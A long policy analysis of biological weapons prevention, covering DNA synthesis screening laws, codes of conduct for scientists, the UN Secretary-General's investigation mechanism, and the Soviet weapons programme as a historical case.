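A start-up funded only by investors, or a private individual, can still buy synthetic DNA from a supplier that does no screening. The Select Agent Program already covers certain viral genomes, but neither the start-up nor its supplier has to screen orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

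NTI notes that a supplier selling to both private buyers and buyers covered by the policy may choose to screen everyone. A supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to screen. The policy mentions encouraging screening of all orders but includes no way to enforce it, and a future president could rewrite the entire policy.

The signatories of an open letter published on 3 June 2026 asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. They are listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) and include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Nobel-winning protein designer David Baker, and Emily Leproust, who runs Twist Bioscience. They called the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed" and said the case for screening did not depend on it.

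Two bipartisan bills would do roughly what they asked. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to verify customers and screen orders against a list of sequences drawn up by the Department of Commerce. The bill also provides for audits and adversarial testing, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports it. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

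NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a term ends, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

### Why companies asked for a rule

Responsible DNA suppliers did a good deal of screening voluntarily, but others did less, and the responsible firms eventually asked the government to regulate all suppliers. Industries rarely request regulation, but these firms had a problem with free riding. Screening meant paying for software and staff, an expense competitors could avoid by not screening. Investigators would also have trouble tracing misused DNA to a supplier that kept no records.

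Large companies might also favour rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, take this risk seriously because big firms find compliance easier. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) finds the worry largely unpersuasive because the market is fragmented and cheap screening tools are available. SecureDNA, which began at MIT, and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, both offer free tools. But small firms would still have to pay someone to investigate doubtful customers, so they could find the rules a burden.

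Voluntary screening probably made a binding rule easier to write. It showed that companies could screen orders on an industrial scale, and it supplied most of the elements of NSTM-6, including keeping records for eight years. But it probably also made a binding rule seem less urgent to the government, since a 2015 study found that American suppliers were widely following the voluntary guidance.

### Rules in other countries

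In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would go further than NSTM-6 by binding all suppliers in the EU, whoever their customers are. National authorities would audit the suppliers, and penalties could reach 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that covers customers, suppliers and makers of benchtop machines. IFP reports that the government has since named compulsory screening as a priority. A British cost-benefit analysis that IFP cites put the gain at £3.50 for every £1 spent, or £150 million a year after costs. Most of that gain is the value of avoided pandemics, so the result depends heavily on how likely the analysts thought an attack was.

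New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening policy, though two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the industry consortium. This gap is large because, by IFP's count, China has a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, compared with a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the EU.

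US funding and demand have some influence on DNA suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA. They think a rule covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

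### One supplier that does not screen

An attacker needs only one supplier that fails to screen orders, so critics can reasonably question how much screening by most others helps. Estimates of how much screening takes place differ widely. According to NTI's undated profile *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, the consortium's members account for 80 percent of the world market, so about one order in five is probably unscreened. Zakaria and colleagues cite an IBBIS survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers, or about 10 percent.

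Both figures could be right, because a few large companies sell most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without advertising it. But an attacker can pick a company that doesn't screen, so the number of companies that screen is more worrying than their share of the market.

IFP replies that attackers can't easily tell which suppliers screen. Suppose 80 percent of companies do, and each catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. If attackers choose suppliers at random, companies will catch 72 percent of first attempts, and some of those attempts will lead to a police investigation. If attackers know which companies to avoid, companies will catch none. In IFP's model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent brought little benefit, but results improved rapidly once coverage passed 50 or 60 percent. IFP therefore wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen by 2030.

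IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2 percent of cars had it. The comparison makes DNA screening look somewhat more effective than it is. Car owners report thefts within hours, while nobody may notice misused DNA until people fall ill. Car thieves also steal repeatedly and learn from one another's arrests, but would-be bioterrorists have no such arrests to learn from.

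The new American policy may also reduce the uncertainty that IFP relies on. Scientists who must buy from certified suppliers need a list of them, and anyone else who sees the list can work out which suppliers aren't certified. A law covering every supplier would largely remove this problem within the United States.

The objection shows that screening cannot stop everyone, but the reply makes a fair case that it could stop or deter many people if most suppliers took part. It is uncertain how long that will remain true. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio the day after NSTM-6 appeared, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) accept that advances in biology and AI have made checks on gene-length orders insufficient on their own. They are funding work on shorter sequences and benchtop machines, and say they would make screening a lower priority if it stopped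 being effective.

IFP's argument also assumes that the attacker fears the police, but a government with a secret weapons programme has no reason to fear its own police.

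## Codes of conduct and security education for scientists

The people in a laboratory usually know much more about the purpose of their work than a DNA supplier or a customs officer, who often has to judge it from a single order. Codes of conduct encourage scientists to act on that knowledge, and courses on biological weapons teach them what to look for.

### What counts as a code

A code of conduct is a written set of standards for how members of a profession or organisation should behave. Dando and Rappert (2005), in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, distinguish codes that advise, codes that guide and codes that regulate. The term often covers all three, but they differ in how much they require and in the consequences of ignoring them.

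- **Aspirational statements** set out values, such as using biology only for peaceful purposes. Nobody checks whether a scientist lives up to them.
- **Educational guidance** helps people apply those values. In 2004, for example, the American Medical Association asked doctors to assess the foreseeable consequences of a research project before joining it.
- **Enforceable rules** form part of a job contract or a licence, so a technician who breaks them can lose the job or the right to do the work.

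Rappert and Dando, in *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct with Dual-Use Perspectives*, trace the idea of a code of conduct for scientists to 1968, when a *New Scientist* editorial called for one and another author discussed an identity card for scientists. A 2024 article from the Indian defence institute IDSA lists codes written since the early 2000s by groups including American microbiologists, the Dutch academy of sciences and the DIYbio community of amateur biologists. The best-known international texts are aspirational.

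Suppose a technician at a vaccine institute sees that new fermenters are producing far more bacteria than the vaccine could need. For a code to do any good, four things have to happen:

1. She knows that the Convention bans biological agents in quantities that have no peaceful justification.
2. She realises that this may apply to her own work, although her manager calls it vaccine production.
3. She can report it to somebody who is independent of the manager and able to act.
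4. She can do so without losing her job or going to prison.

### What states and academies agreed

In 1986 the parties to the Convention called for the ban's "inclusion in textbooks and in medical, scientific and military educational programmes", as the National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) records. They first devoted a year's meetings to scientists' conduct in 2005. Experts met for two weeks that June, and the parties admitted 23 scientific and professional bodies as "guests of the meeting", according to Feakes and colleagues.

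In December, 87 parties agreed to encourage voluntary codes but left the details to scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*. Germany had proposed requiring a licence for anyone working in genetic engineering or with disease-causing microbes, which people would get only after training in the Convention and in ethical decisions. The parties instead accepted that codes should make people understand the foreseeable consequences of their work without placing "undue constraints" on research, according to Rappert, Chevrier and Dando's *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC*. They also agreed that codes should cover managers and technical staff as well as scientists. Including technical staff was sensible because a technician may be the first to notice that the quantities are wrong.

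That November the InterAcademy Panel, a worldwide network of science academies, had published a statement to guide people writing codes. IAP (2005) has five principles, on awareness, laboratory safety and security, education, accountability and oversight. Sixty-eight academies endorsed it, including those of the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Under accountability, scientists who learn of a violation of the Convention "should raise their concerns with appropriate people, authorities and agencies". Under the statement, scientists should also refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind". This rules out very little, since almost any experiment on a dangerous germ could also produce some medical knowledge.

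### The Tianjin guidelines

The most prominent recent text began as a proposal that China and Pakistan made in 2016. Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the academies' network, by then called the InterAcademy Partnership, turned it into a set of guidelines in 2021. Scientists and governance experts from more than 20 countries commented on drafts. China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), a paper for a meeting of the Convention, gives the ten principles in full. In brief, they are:

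1. **Ethical standards:** use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against its misuse.
2. **Laws and norms:** know and obey the rules, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. **Responsible conduct:** prevent misconduct, and be aware that biology could help make weapons.
4. **Research participants:** protect the people and animals in a study.
5. **Managing research:** consider security at every stage, and set up oversight.
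6. **Education:** train staff at all levels, with regular training in ethics for scientists.
7. **Publication:** balance the benefits of sharing results against the possible harm.
8. **Public engagement:** explain the science and respond to people's concerns.
9. **Institutions:** keep expertise, equipment and buildings from harmful use.
10. **International cooperation:** share good practice, and offer help when a threat appears.

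None of the ten guidelines tells scientists to report violations, although the academies' 2005 statement did. The guidelines cover training and institutions in more detail than that statement, but they would give the technician at the vaccine institute less reason to speak up.

In 2022 the WHO published a broader document, the *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*. It is also non-binding, and its advice is for governments, funders and publishers as well as scientists. IDSA notes that it describes how education and training can help manage biological risks.

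Supporters of the Tianjin guidelines want the parties to the Convention to endorse them. IAP's *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* points to chemistry, where the OPCW commissioned a similar text in 2015, the Hague Ethical Guidelines, and major chemistry associations built it into professional training. IAP, the academies' network, helped write the Tianjin guidelines, so it is an advocate for them. The chemistry example suggests that official backing helps a voluntary text to spread, but not that chemists behave differently as a result.

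The parties have struggled to agree even on this. The drafters worked closely with the US State Department and China's foreign ministry, according to IAP. At the 2022 review conference, the United States argued for endorsing the guidelines. In October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed that the parties "welcome" them as one useful model. Two months later, the United States refused to endorse them in a text that mentioned no other guidelines, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), which links the change in the US position to national politics.

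CBW Events reports that when the United States proposed deleting the sentence in August 2026, Iran suggested that the group merely "take note" of the guidelines. China replied that earlier drafts had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". None of these verbs would require laboratories to do anything. The dispute mainly harms the guidelines' publicity, since a university has less reason to adopt guidelines that governments cannot agree to mention.

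### How much scientists know

The best-known evidence on awareness comes from seminars that Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert ran between October 2004 and May 2005. They wrote to 85 university departments and held 25 seminars, all but one in the UK. Audiences were usually smaller than 40, and several hundred people took part in total. Earlier interviews had suggested that British biologists knew little about the subject, so Dando and Rappert chose discussion over a questionnaire that people might misunderstand or resent. They showed slides on controversial experiments, asked whether scientists should have done or published the work, and recorded the answers. They then analysed the transcripts separately.

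One slide described the Australian mousepox experiment that helped prompt the Fink report. Dando and Rappert report that it would be "extremely unusual" for more than 10 percent of an audience to have heard of the experiment. Participants almost never mentioned the Convention, and those who did rarely understood it. No one explained how advances in biology might help make a weapon, even to dismiss the idea.

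Many participants thought controls were pointless because someone would eventually do any given experiment. Dando and Rappert had planned to find where people became uneasy, starting with synthetic poliovirus and then the recreation of the 1918 influenza virus. They dropped the influenza slide because audiences that considered science unstoppable saw no limit to discuss. Participants also said that results inevitably spread once an experiment is done, while some argued that publication was safe because other laboratories struggle to repeat the work from a paper. These two views are hard to reconcile, and the discussion improved when the organisers set one against the other.

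The seminars have clear limits as a survey. Departments that agreed to host one may have been more interested than average, in which case general awareness was even lower. But the seminars could also have understated awareness, since a biologist may have heard of the Convention without knowing about one mouse experiment or bringing up the Convention in an hour's discussion. The findings are also more than twenty years old. Arguments over bird flu research and the origins of COVID-19 have probably made risky experiments much more familiar since then, though not necessarily the Convention.

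In similar seminars, Rappert and colleagues found that life scientists in South Africa, the United States and other European countries were also generally unaware of the ban. According to Dando's CV, published by WFCC, a federation of microbe collections, the seminars later reached a total of more than 2,500 participants in 13 countries, who with few exceptions had "hardly thought about" dual use.

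Universities were doing little to change this. Minehata and Revill (2010), in *Preventing the development and use of Biological Weapons in the 21st Century*, cite surveys in Europe, Japan and Israel that found little teaching on the subject. Existing courses were full, departments lacked the time and money to design new ones, few lecturers knew the field, and some doubted it was worth teaching. Many British lecturers considered biological weapons irrelevant or only slightly relevant to a life science degree. The Working Group's draft proposes an international education network that could produce free teaching materials, which would help willing lecturers but wouldn't make room in a full timetable.

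It is harder to tell whether teaching changes what scientists do, and the seminars were not designed to test this. According to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Biological Weapons Convention Conclude Meeting* (2005), the parties wanted codes to be evaluated for effectiveness. A good approach might be to train staff in some departments and not others, then compare how often each group changes a risky plan or asks a safety committee for advice. Counting the people who attended a course, or who can name the treaty afterwards, gives little indication of whether any of them would confront a manager.

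### Reporting a suspicion

A scientist who knows the rules and suspects a violation may have nobody to tell. The academies' statement calls for reporting concerns to "appropriate people, authorities and agencies" but does not name them. An American university biologist could go to a safety committee or the FBI, but in a government weapons laboratory the obvious authorities are the people running the programme. The Convention offers no alternative, because only governments can use its complaint procedures and its support unit could not investigate an individual's report.

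Neither the academies' statement nor the Tianjin guidelines promise protection to scientists who speak up. National laws sometimes protect employees who report wrongdoing, but they seldom cover those who reveal secret military work to outsiders. In 1992, the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov wrote in a Moscow newspaper that his institute had developed new nerve agents. The authorities jailed him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994.

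Universities and companies could fix much of this for their own staff with an enforceable code that names an independent contact, forbids retaliation and requires a confidential first check. The confidential check matters because a mistaken suspicion can wreck an innocent person's career, as Steven Hatfill's experience with the FBI showed. A government that is hiding a weapons programme will not offer its staff the same protection.

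### Scientists who know and carry on

Senior scientists in the Soviet and South African programmes knew about the ban and kept working, so they would have learned nothing new from a lecture on the Convention. Some people in such programmes follow orders because they could lose their career or their freedom if they refused. Others are convinced the work is right. Minehata and Revill quote the scholar Jeanne Guillemin, who found that one frequent justification for these weapons was the suspicion that an enemy already had them. A scientist who believes that can see the work as protecting the country, and would not accept that its consequences are "only harmful".

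Ethics classes may not help either. Minehata and Revill point out that some writing on medical ethics runs counter to the Convention, including work that discusses "biodeterrence", the idea of holding biological weapons to discourage an attack. Ethics classes teach students to weigh arguments, and a clever student can do so and still decide in favour of a weapon. It therefore makes sense to teach the law alongside ethics, since the Convention bans these weapons "in any circumstances", whatever an enemy does.

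Codes are more useful when a programme relies on people who do not know its real purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme employs 100 such people. Ten percent know the ban well enough to apply it, half of those recognise what they are working on, half of those find somebody to tell, and half of those dare to tell them. Each person then has a 1.25 percent chance of reporting the programme. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 72 percent. If education raised the share who know the ban to 80 percent, at least one report would be almost certain.

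In a police state, however, scientists do not act independently. The same fear can keep all 100 silent, however many of them have studied the Convention. The Soviet programme ran for well over a decade after the Convention took effect before a senior scientist first defected, in 1989.

Education might do more good before a scientist joins a weapons programme. A young biologist who knows the Biological Weapons Convention can ask awkward questions at a job interview and turn the post down while that is still safe. Nobody could count such refusals, and a government with enough applicants would hire someone else, but that person might be less able.

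## Investigating alleged use: the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism

Export controls, DNA screening and codes of conduct are meant to prevent biological attacks. If they fail, or a government claims they have, the UN Secretary-General can send a team to investigate under a power known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism. The mechanism also covers chemical weapons, but the OPCW now handles nearly all of those cases. For biological weapons, it is the only international means of investigating alleged use, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

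The Mechanism's mandate covers only alleged use, so it is not a form of verification. If a defector reports that a government is growing anthrax in a disguised vaccine plant, the Secretary-General cannot send a team, because nobody has alleged an attack. If enemy soldiers fall ill with anthrax a month later, he can send one, but the team will investigate the illness and has no general right to search the country for other plants.

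### "Yellow rain" and the legal basis

Around 1980 the United States accused Laos and Vietnam of attacking Hmong villagers with chemicals and toxins, which refugees described as yellow rain. It also accused Vietnam of using chemical weapons in Cambodia, and the Soviet Union of using them in Afghanistan. The UN General Assembly voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for an impartial investigation. The accused governments kept out the investigation's experts, who could not determine from outside whether the accusations were true.

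*Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) reports that independent specialists later concluded that yellow rain probably had a natural cause. Matthew Meselson and other scientists argued that the yellow spots were the droppings of wild bees. If they were right, the United States had mistaken a natural substance for a weapon despite having excellent laboratories.

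In 1982 the Assembly turned this single inquiry into a general power. It asked the Secretary-General to investigate possible violations of the Geneva Protocol, keep lists of experts and laboratories, and devise procedures. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against.

The power proved useful in the Iran–Iraq war, when UN teams repeatedly confirmed between 1984 and 1988 that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Both superpowers at first opposed these missions, the Soviet Union because it thought the Security Council should decide on investigations and the United States because it hoped Iraq would win. By 1987 opposition had faded enough for the Assembly to adopt a permanent version of the Mechanism without a vote. In Resolution 620 of August 1988, the Security Council encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate promptly when any member state reported possible use, and promised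 to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons again.

The mechanism has strong political support, but states have only a weak legal duty to admit its investigators. General Assembly resolutions do not bind UN members, and Security Council Resolution 620 does not order any state to admit a team.

### From request to report

The procedure appears in the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989), whose guidelines the General Assembly endorsed in 1990. Any UN member can start the procedure by reporting a suspected attack. UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures*, revised in 2007 to deal better with biology, lists what the report should contain. An outbreak of a disease not normally found in the area could prompt a report. The accuser should also provide dates, places, numbers of victims and any samples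 it has.

The Secretary-General alone decides whether to investigate, and should make that decision within 24 hours if possible. He can consult specialists and ask the accuser for more information. If the evidence warrants a visit, he should refuse one only in extraordinary circumstances, and should explain any refusal. The permanent members of the Security Council cannot veto his decision, although a Secretary-General who hopes for a second term needs their support.

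He then chooses a team from a roster of experts nominated by governments, and should send it within another 48 hours if possible. Meanwhile his staff negotiate with the host country. Under the guidelines, the host should protect the site, let the team interview anyone it needs to, and allow samples to leave without customs inspection. The host may appoint an observer and receive duplicate samples. But all the guidelines are only recommendations, so a host can refuse.

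On site, the team examines patients, reads medical records, interviews witnesses and collects samples. The best samples are those that team members take themselves and keep in their custody. It is hard to prove that nobody switched a vial supplied by a local doctor. The team also sends the laboratories clean samples that they cannot tell from the suspect ones. If a laboratory reports anthrax in clean soil, the team knows that something has gone wrong. Two laboratories do the analysis, and a third joins in if their results conflict or are inconclusive.

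The team's report covers the evidence, how far it supports the allegation and any dissenting opinions. The Secretary-General sends the findings to all UN members, who decide how to respond. Individual governments can impose sanctions, and the Security Council can order measures that bind all members. Any permanent member of the Council can veto those measures, even though it could not stop the investigation.

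### The missions of 1992 and 2013

In 1992 Mozambique accused rebels of a chemical attack, and the UN team could not confirm the attack. That year Armenia requested a mission to clear itself of an Azerbaijani accusation, and the team found no evidence of chemical weapons. Armenia's request shows why an innocent government might welcome investigators.

Nobody used the Mechanism again until March 2013, when Syria asked for an investigation of an alleged chemical attack that it blamed on rebels. France, Britain and the United States reported other incidents. A team set out five months later, far past the 48-hour target, and reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days after it arrived, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of the city. The investigators happened to be a short drive away, but they still needed five days to get there.

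The UN mission found sarin in rockets and in the surrounding area, and 85 percent of the blood samples tested positive, according to RFE/RL. The mission reported "clear and convincing evidence" of chemical weapons use in Ghouta, as quoted in EA WorldView's *The Conclusions of the Final Report of the UN Mission*. The final report also concluded that chemical weapons had been used on a smaller scale in four other places, according to IELR Blog's *UN Commission Issues Report Confirming Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (2013). Jakob and colleagues count only four confirmed cases out of seven, perhaps because the evidence outside Ghouta was weaker.

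The team's mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible. Britain, France and the United States said its findings left no doubt that the Syrian government was responsible. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under American and Russian pressure. In August 2015 the Security Council created a separate body to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, a mandate that UNODA describes as unique in the history of such investigations. That mandate expired in 2017.

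The Secretary-General can include attribution in a mission's mandate, and under the guidelines a team should report any evidence it finds about a weapon's origin. But a host government is less likely to admit a team that may name it as the culprit, so a team may need a mandate without attribution to get in.

### Why biology would be harder

No Secretary-General has yet sent a mission to investigate a suspected attack with a living pathogen. The Syria mission is an imperfect guide to how one would work, because it could draw on a standing organisation, the OPCW. The OPCW supplied inspectors, and the United Nations (2013) thanked OPCW-designated laboratories in five European countries for their help. The WHO also sent specialists and could do so again for a biological investigation, but most of the team would be people with other jobs.

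Evidence of a biological attack would also be less clear than evidence of a chemical one. Sarin does not occur in nature, so finding it in a rocket comes close to proving an attack. Finding plague bacteria proves less because they occur naturally, and even a genetically engineered microbe might have escaped from a legitimate laboratory. An outbreak may begin days or weeks before anyone asks for an investigation, so the team may have to rely partly on samples that other people took.

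Suppose, using invented figures, that of 1,000 unusual outbreaks, 950 are natural, 40 are laboratory accidents and 10 are attacks. Suppose also that the microbe closely matches a laboratory strain in 80 percent of the accidents and attacks, and in 1 percent of the natural outbreaks. There would then be matches in 32 accidents, 8 attacks and 9 or 10 natural outbreaks. A match raises the chance that an outbreak was an attack from 1 percent to about 16 percent, but an accident is still four times as likely as an attack.

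Investigators then trace where the patients were infected. Suppose 60 percent of attacks begin in several distant places at once, compared with 5 percent of other outbreaks, whether or not the strain matches. An outbreak that begins this way and has a matching strain then has about a 70 percent chance of being an attack. However, a careful attacker could release the germ in only one place. The genome helps considerably in telling a natural outbreak from one that came from a laboratory, but telling an accident from an attack takes interviews and hospital records, which are hard to get without entering the country.

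### Experts on call

In July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's twice-yearly newsletter, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). UNODA keeps the names confidential. The laboratories are unevenly spread across regions. In November 2024, when there were 92, about half were in the UN's Western group and only one was in Latin America or the Caribbean. An accused government could cite that imbalance to question a result.

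Experts can be on the roster without being trained as investigators. The basic course in Johannesburg in July 2026 had 16 participants and was the seventh since 2022. If the others were of similar size, the seven courses trained about 110 people, equal to roughly a sixth of the present roster. Some experts on the roster trained before 2022, but other trained experts have left it. UNODA also tests each year whether experts and laboratories respond to a call.

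Germany has organised two large field exercises simulating full investigations. In the first, in 2014, small national teams that already knew one another each took on part of the work. The organisers judged this unworkable. In the second, which ended in Berlin in 2022, the head of mission formed teams from whoever was available, which is closer to what would happen in a real crisis. UNODA scheduled a pilot simulation in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

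The laboratories have their own exercises. Germany's Robert Koch Institute sends them test samples of toxins, bacteria and viruses, and the Swiss Spiez Laboratory has held yearly workshops since 2015. Workshop participants have warned against new automated tests whose workings outsiders cannot examine. Such a test might be accurate but still a poor choice for producing evidence that a hostile government will try to discredit.

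Nearly all this preparation depends on donations. In the newsletter's January 2026 issue, UNODA warned that funding for the year was "less predictable" and might force it to do less. Britain gave another $847,500 in March, and UNODA ran three courses in the first seven months of the year, one of them online. This funding is enough to maintain a network but not to pay for a standing team.

### Russia's objections

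In 2020 Russia proposed that governments deal with alleged biological attacks only through the Biological Weapons Convention. Complaints under the Convention go to the Security Council, so the proposal would have let the permanent members veto an investigation. The General Assembly's disarmament committee rejected Russia's draft by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran supported the draft as a whole but voted against the paragraph on the Council, which it thought Western countries dominated.

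Russia's drafts of 2021 and 2022 left out the Council and asked only for a review of the guidelines, arguing that science had changed since the 1980s. Both failed, by 64 votes to 31 and by 65 to 30, with 77 abstentions each time. The argument is reasonable on its own, since the guidelines predate modern genome sequencing, but the Secretary-General can already revise them and updated the technical appendices in 2007. Opponents feared that a review would give Russia another chance to weaken the Mechanism's independence. Russia strengthened that fear when it used the Convention's meetings to propose separate rules for investigations through the Council.

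The many abstentions suggest that support for the Mechanism is weaker than the defeats imply. Some non-aligned countries have long played down its role in the Convention, apparently because they fear it could become a reason not to negotiate a binding verification agreement.

### An outbreak behind a closed border

Suppose pneumonic plague breaks out in a city where doctors have never seen it. Rebels control half the city, and an army research institute stands nearby. The government blames travellers and closes the area to foreigners. A neighbouring state suspects that the army has attacked the rebels with plague, but the outbreak could also be natural or the result of a leak from the institute.

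The WHO might try to investigate first, but it too would need the country's permission to enter. Its 2024 framework for studying the origins of outbreaks also excludes deliberate releases from laboratories. NTI has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism, based in the Secretary-General's office, for suspicious outbreaks without enough evidence of an attack to justify a mission. This would fill a gap in the rules, but investigators would still need permission to enter.

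The neighbour can go to the Secretary-General if it has credible evidence of use, such as witnesses who saw an aircraft spraying. Evidence of a leak would not be enough, even if the institute had been making a weapon, because an accident is not use. The neighbour would have to take its suspicions to the Convention's consultations or the Security Council instead. It therefore has a reason to allege an attack even when a leak is more likely.

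If the Secretary-General finds the report credible and the government still refuses entry, the guidelines direct him to look for evidence in neighbouring countries. In December 2025 the Stimson Center, an American research institute, held a workshop in Vienna on how to prepare for such "nonpermissive" conditions. A team at the border could interview refugees and take samples from patients who had crossed. If the bacteria matched a laboratory strain, a natural outbreak would be unlikely. Refugees might remember where people first fell ill, but the team could not check their accounts against the city's hospital records.

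The neighbour might then offer a vial that its spies had taken from the institute. The team could analyse it but could not show where it came from, and the neighbour would have an obvious interest in the result. An honest team would report that the bacteria probably came from a laboratory and that it could not tell an accident from an attack.

The refusal is some evidence of guilt, and the neighbour would probably treat it as a confession. But a government might also keep foreigners out to hide an accident or protect military secrets. *Deterrence without destruction* (Siegmann, 2024) cites the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 as a sign of how hard attribution can be. China's lack of openness has prolonged that dispute, although there is no serious allegation that the pandemic was an attack.

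The Security Council could order the government to admit the team, unless an ally of the government vetoed the order. After a veto, the Secretary-General could only follow events and try again later, when many of the patients would have died or recovered.

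## Four programmes that were not stopped: the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city largely closed to foreigners, where the army had a biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no outside investigator could go there to check for thirteen years. The laboratory was part of the largest known state biological weapons programme. Iraq, South Africa and a Japanese religious sect called Aum Shinrikyo also had programmes, and the safeguards of the time did not stop any of the four.

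Most of today's web of prevention did not exist when these four programmes were running, so they are a better test of the idea of a web than of the current one.

### The Soviet Union

Soviet work on biological weapons went back to the 1920s. Between 1969 and 1971, while diplomats were negotiating the Convention, the leadership secretly decided to expand the work and to use the new techniques of genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates a top-secret order to set up Biopreparat to 1971. The Soviet Union signed the Convention in April 1972 and opened Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise, the following year. The Ministry of Defence controlled the programme, which General Yefim Smirnov led until 1985.

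Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and leading scientists saw that military money could help it catch up. Many officials also refused to believe that Nixon had given up biological weapons. Zilinskas reports that scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing these weapons. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre and complained that the visit was superficial. Agreed inspections might have answered that complaint, but they might not have changed the Soviet decision, because the heads of Soviet intelligence probably already knew that the American programme had ended.

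Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later estimated that about 70,000 people worked on the weapons. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts some 40,000 of them at Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. The cost is still secret, but funding seems to have been ample. According to the Guardian's 2001 obituary of the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik, the defence ministry gave him an unlimited budget and let him recruit 400 of the best scientists. He believed he was building a centre for basic research and learned its real purpose only once it was running.

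The few layers that existed could do little about a programme like this. Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, but a superpower could make most of what it needed. The Soviet Union filled in the yearly declarations without mentioning the weapons, and it could veto any complaint to the Security Council.

Other governments had some warning. American intelligence agencies suspected a programme in the 1970s, but they had little good evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes two historians who called it "meager and often of dubious value". The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk should have been the best clue. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and the Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. That was possible, since anthrax is a livestock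 disease and the region had seen it before. In 1988 Soviet doctors brought autopsy details to the United States to support the story. Several American specialists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, who had already helped to discredit American claims about yellow rain.

The bad-meat explanation was discredited after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes that the KGB failed to find, and these indicated that the victims had breathed in the germs. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city that year. Once it had permission to visit, the team needed only ordinary epidemiology. It interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the army laboratory, and animals had died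 in villages further along the same line. Bad meat would have caused cases wherever people bought it.

By then defectors had exposed the programme itself. Pasechnik fled to Britain in October 1989. Koblentz reports that Pasechnik's information led British and American intelligence to double their estimate of the number of Soviet facilities. The Federation of American Scientists puts the whole effort at ten times what the two governments had believed. Alibek defected in 1992.

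Under pressure from London and Washington, President Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to let British and American specialists visit Biopreparat. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) is a first-hand account of what followed by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every visit. The first team went to four institutes in January 1991. Long negotiations over the arrangements had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but their superiors then contradicted them.

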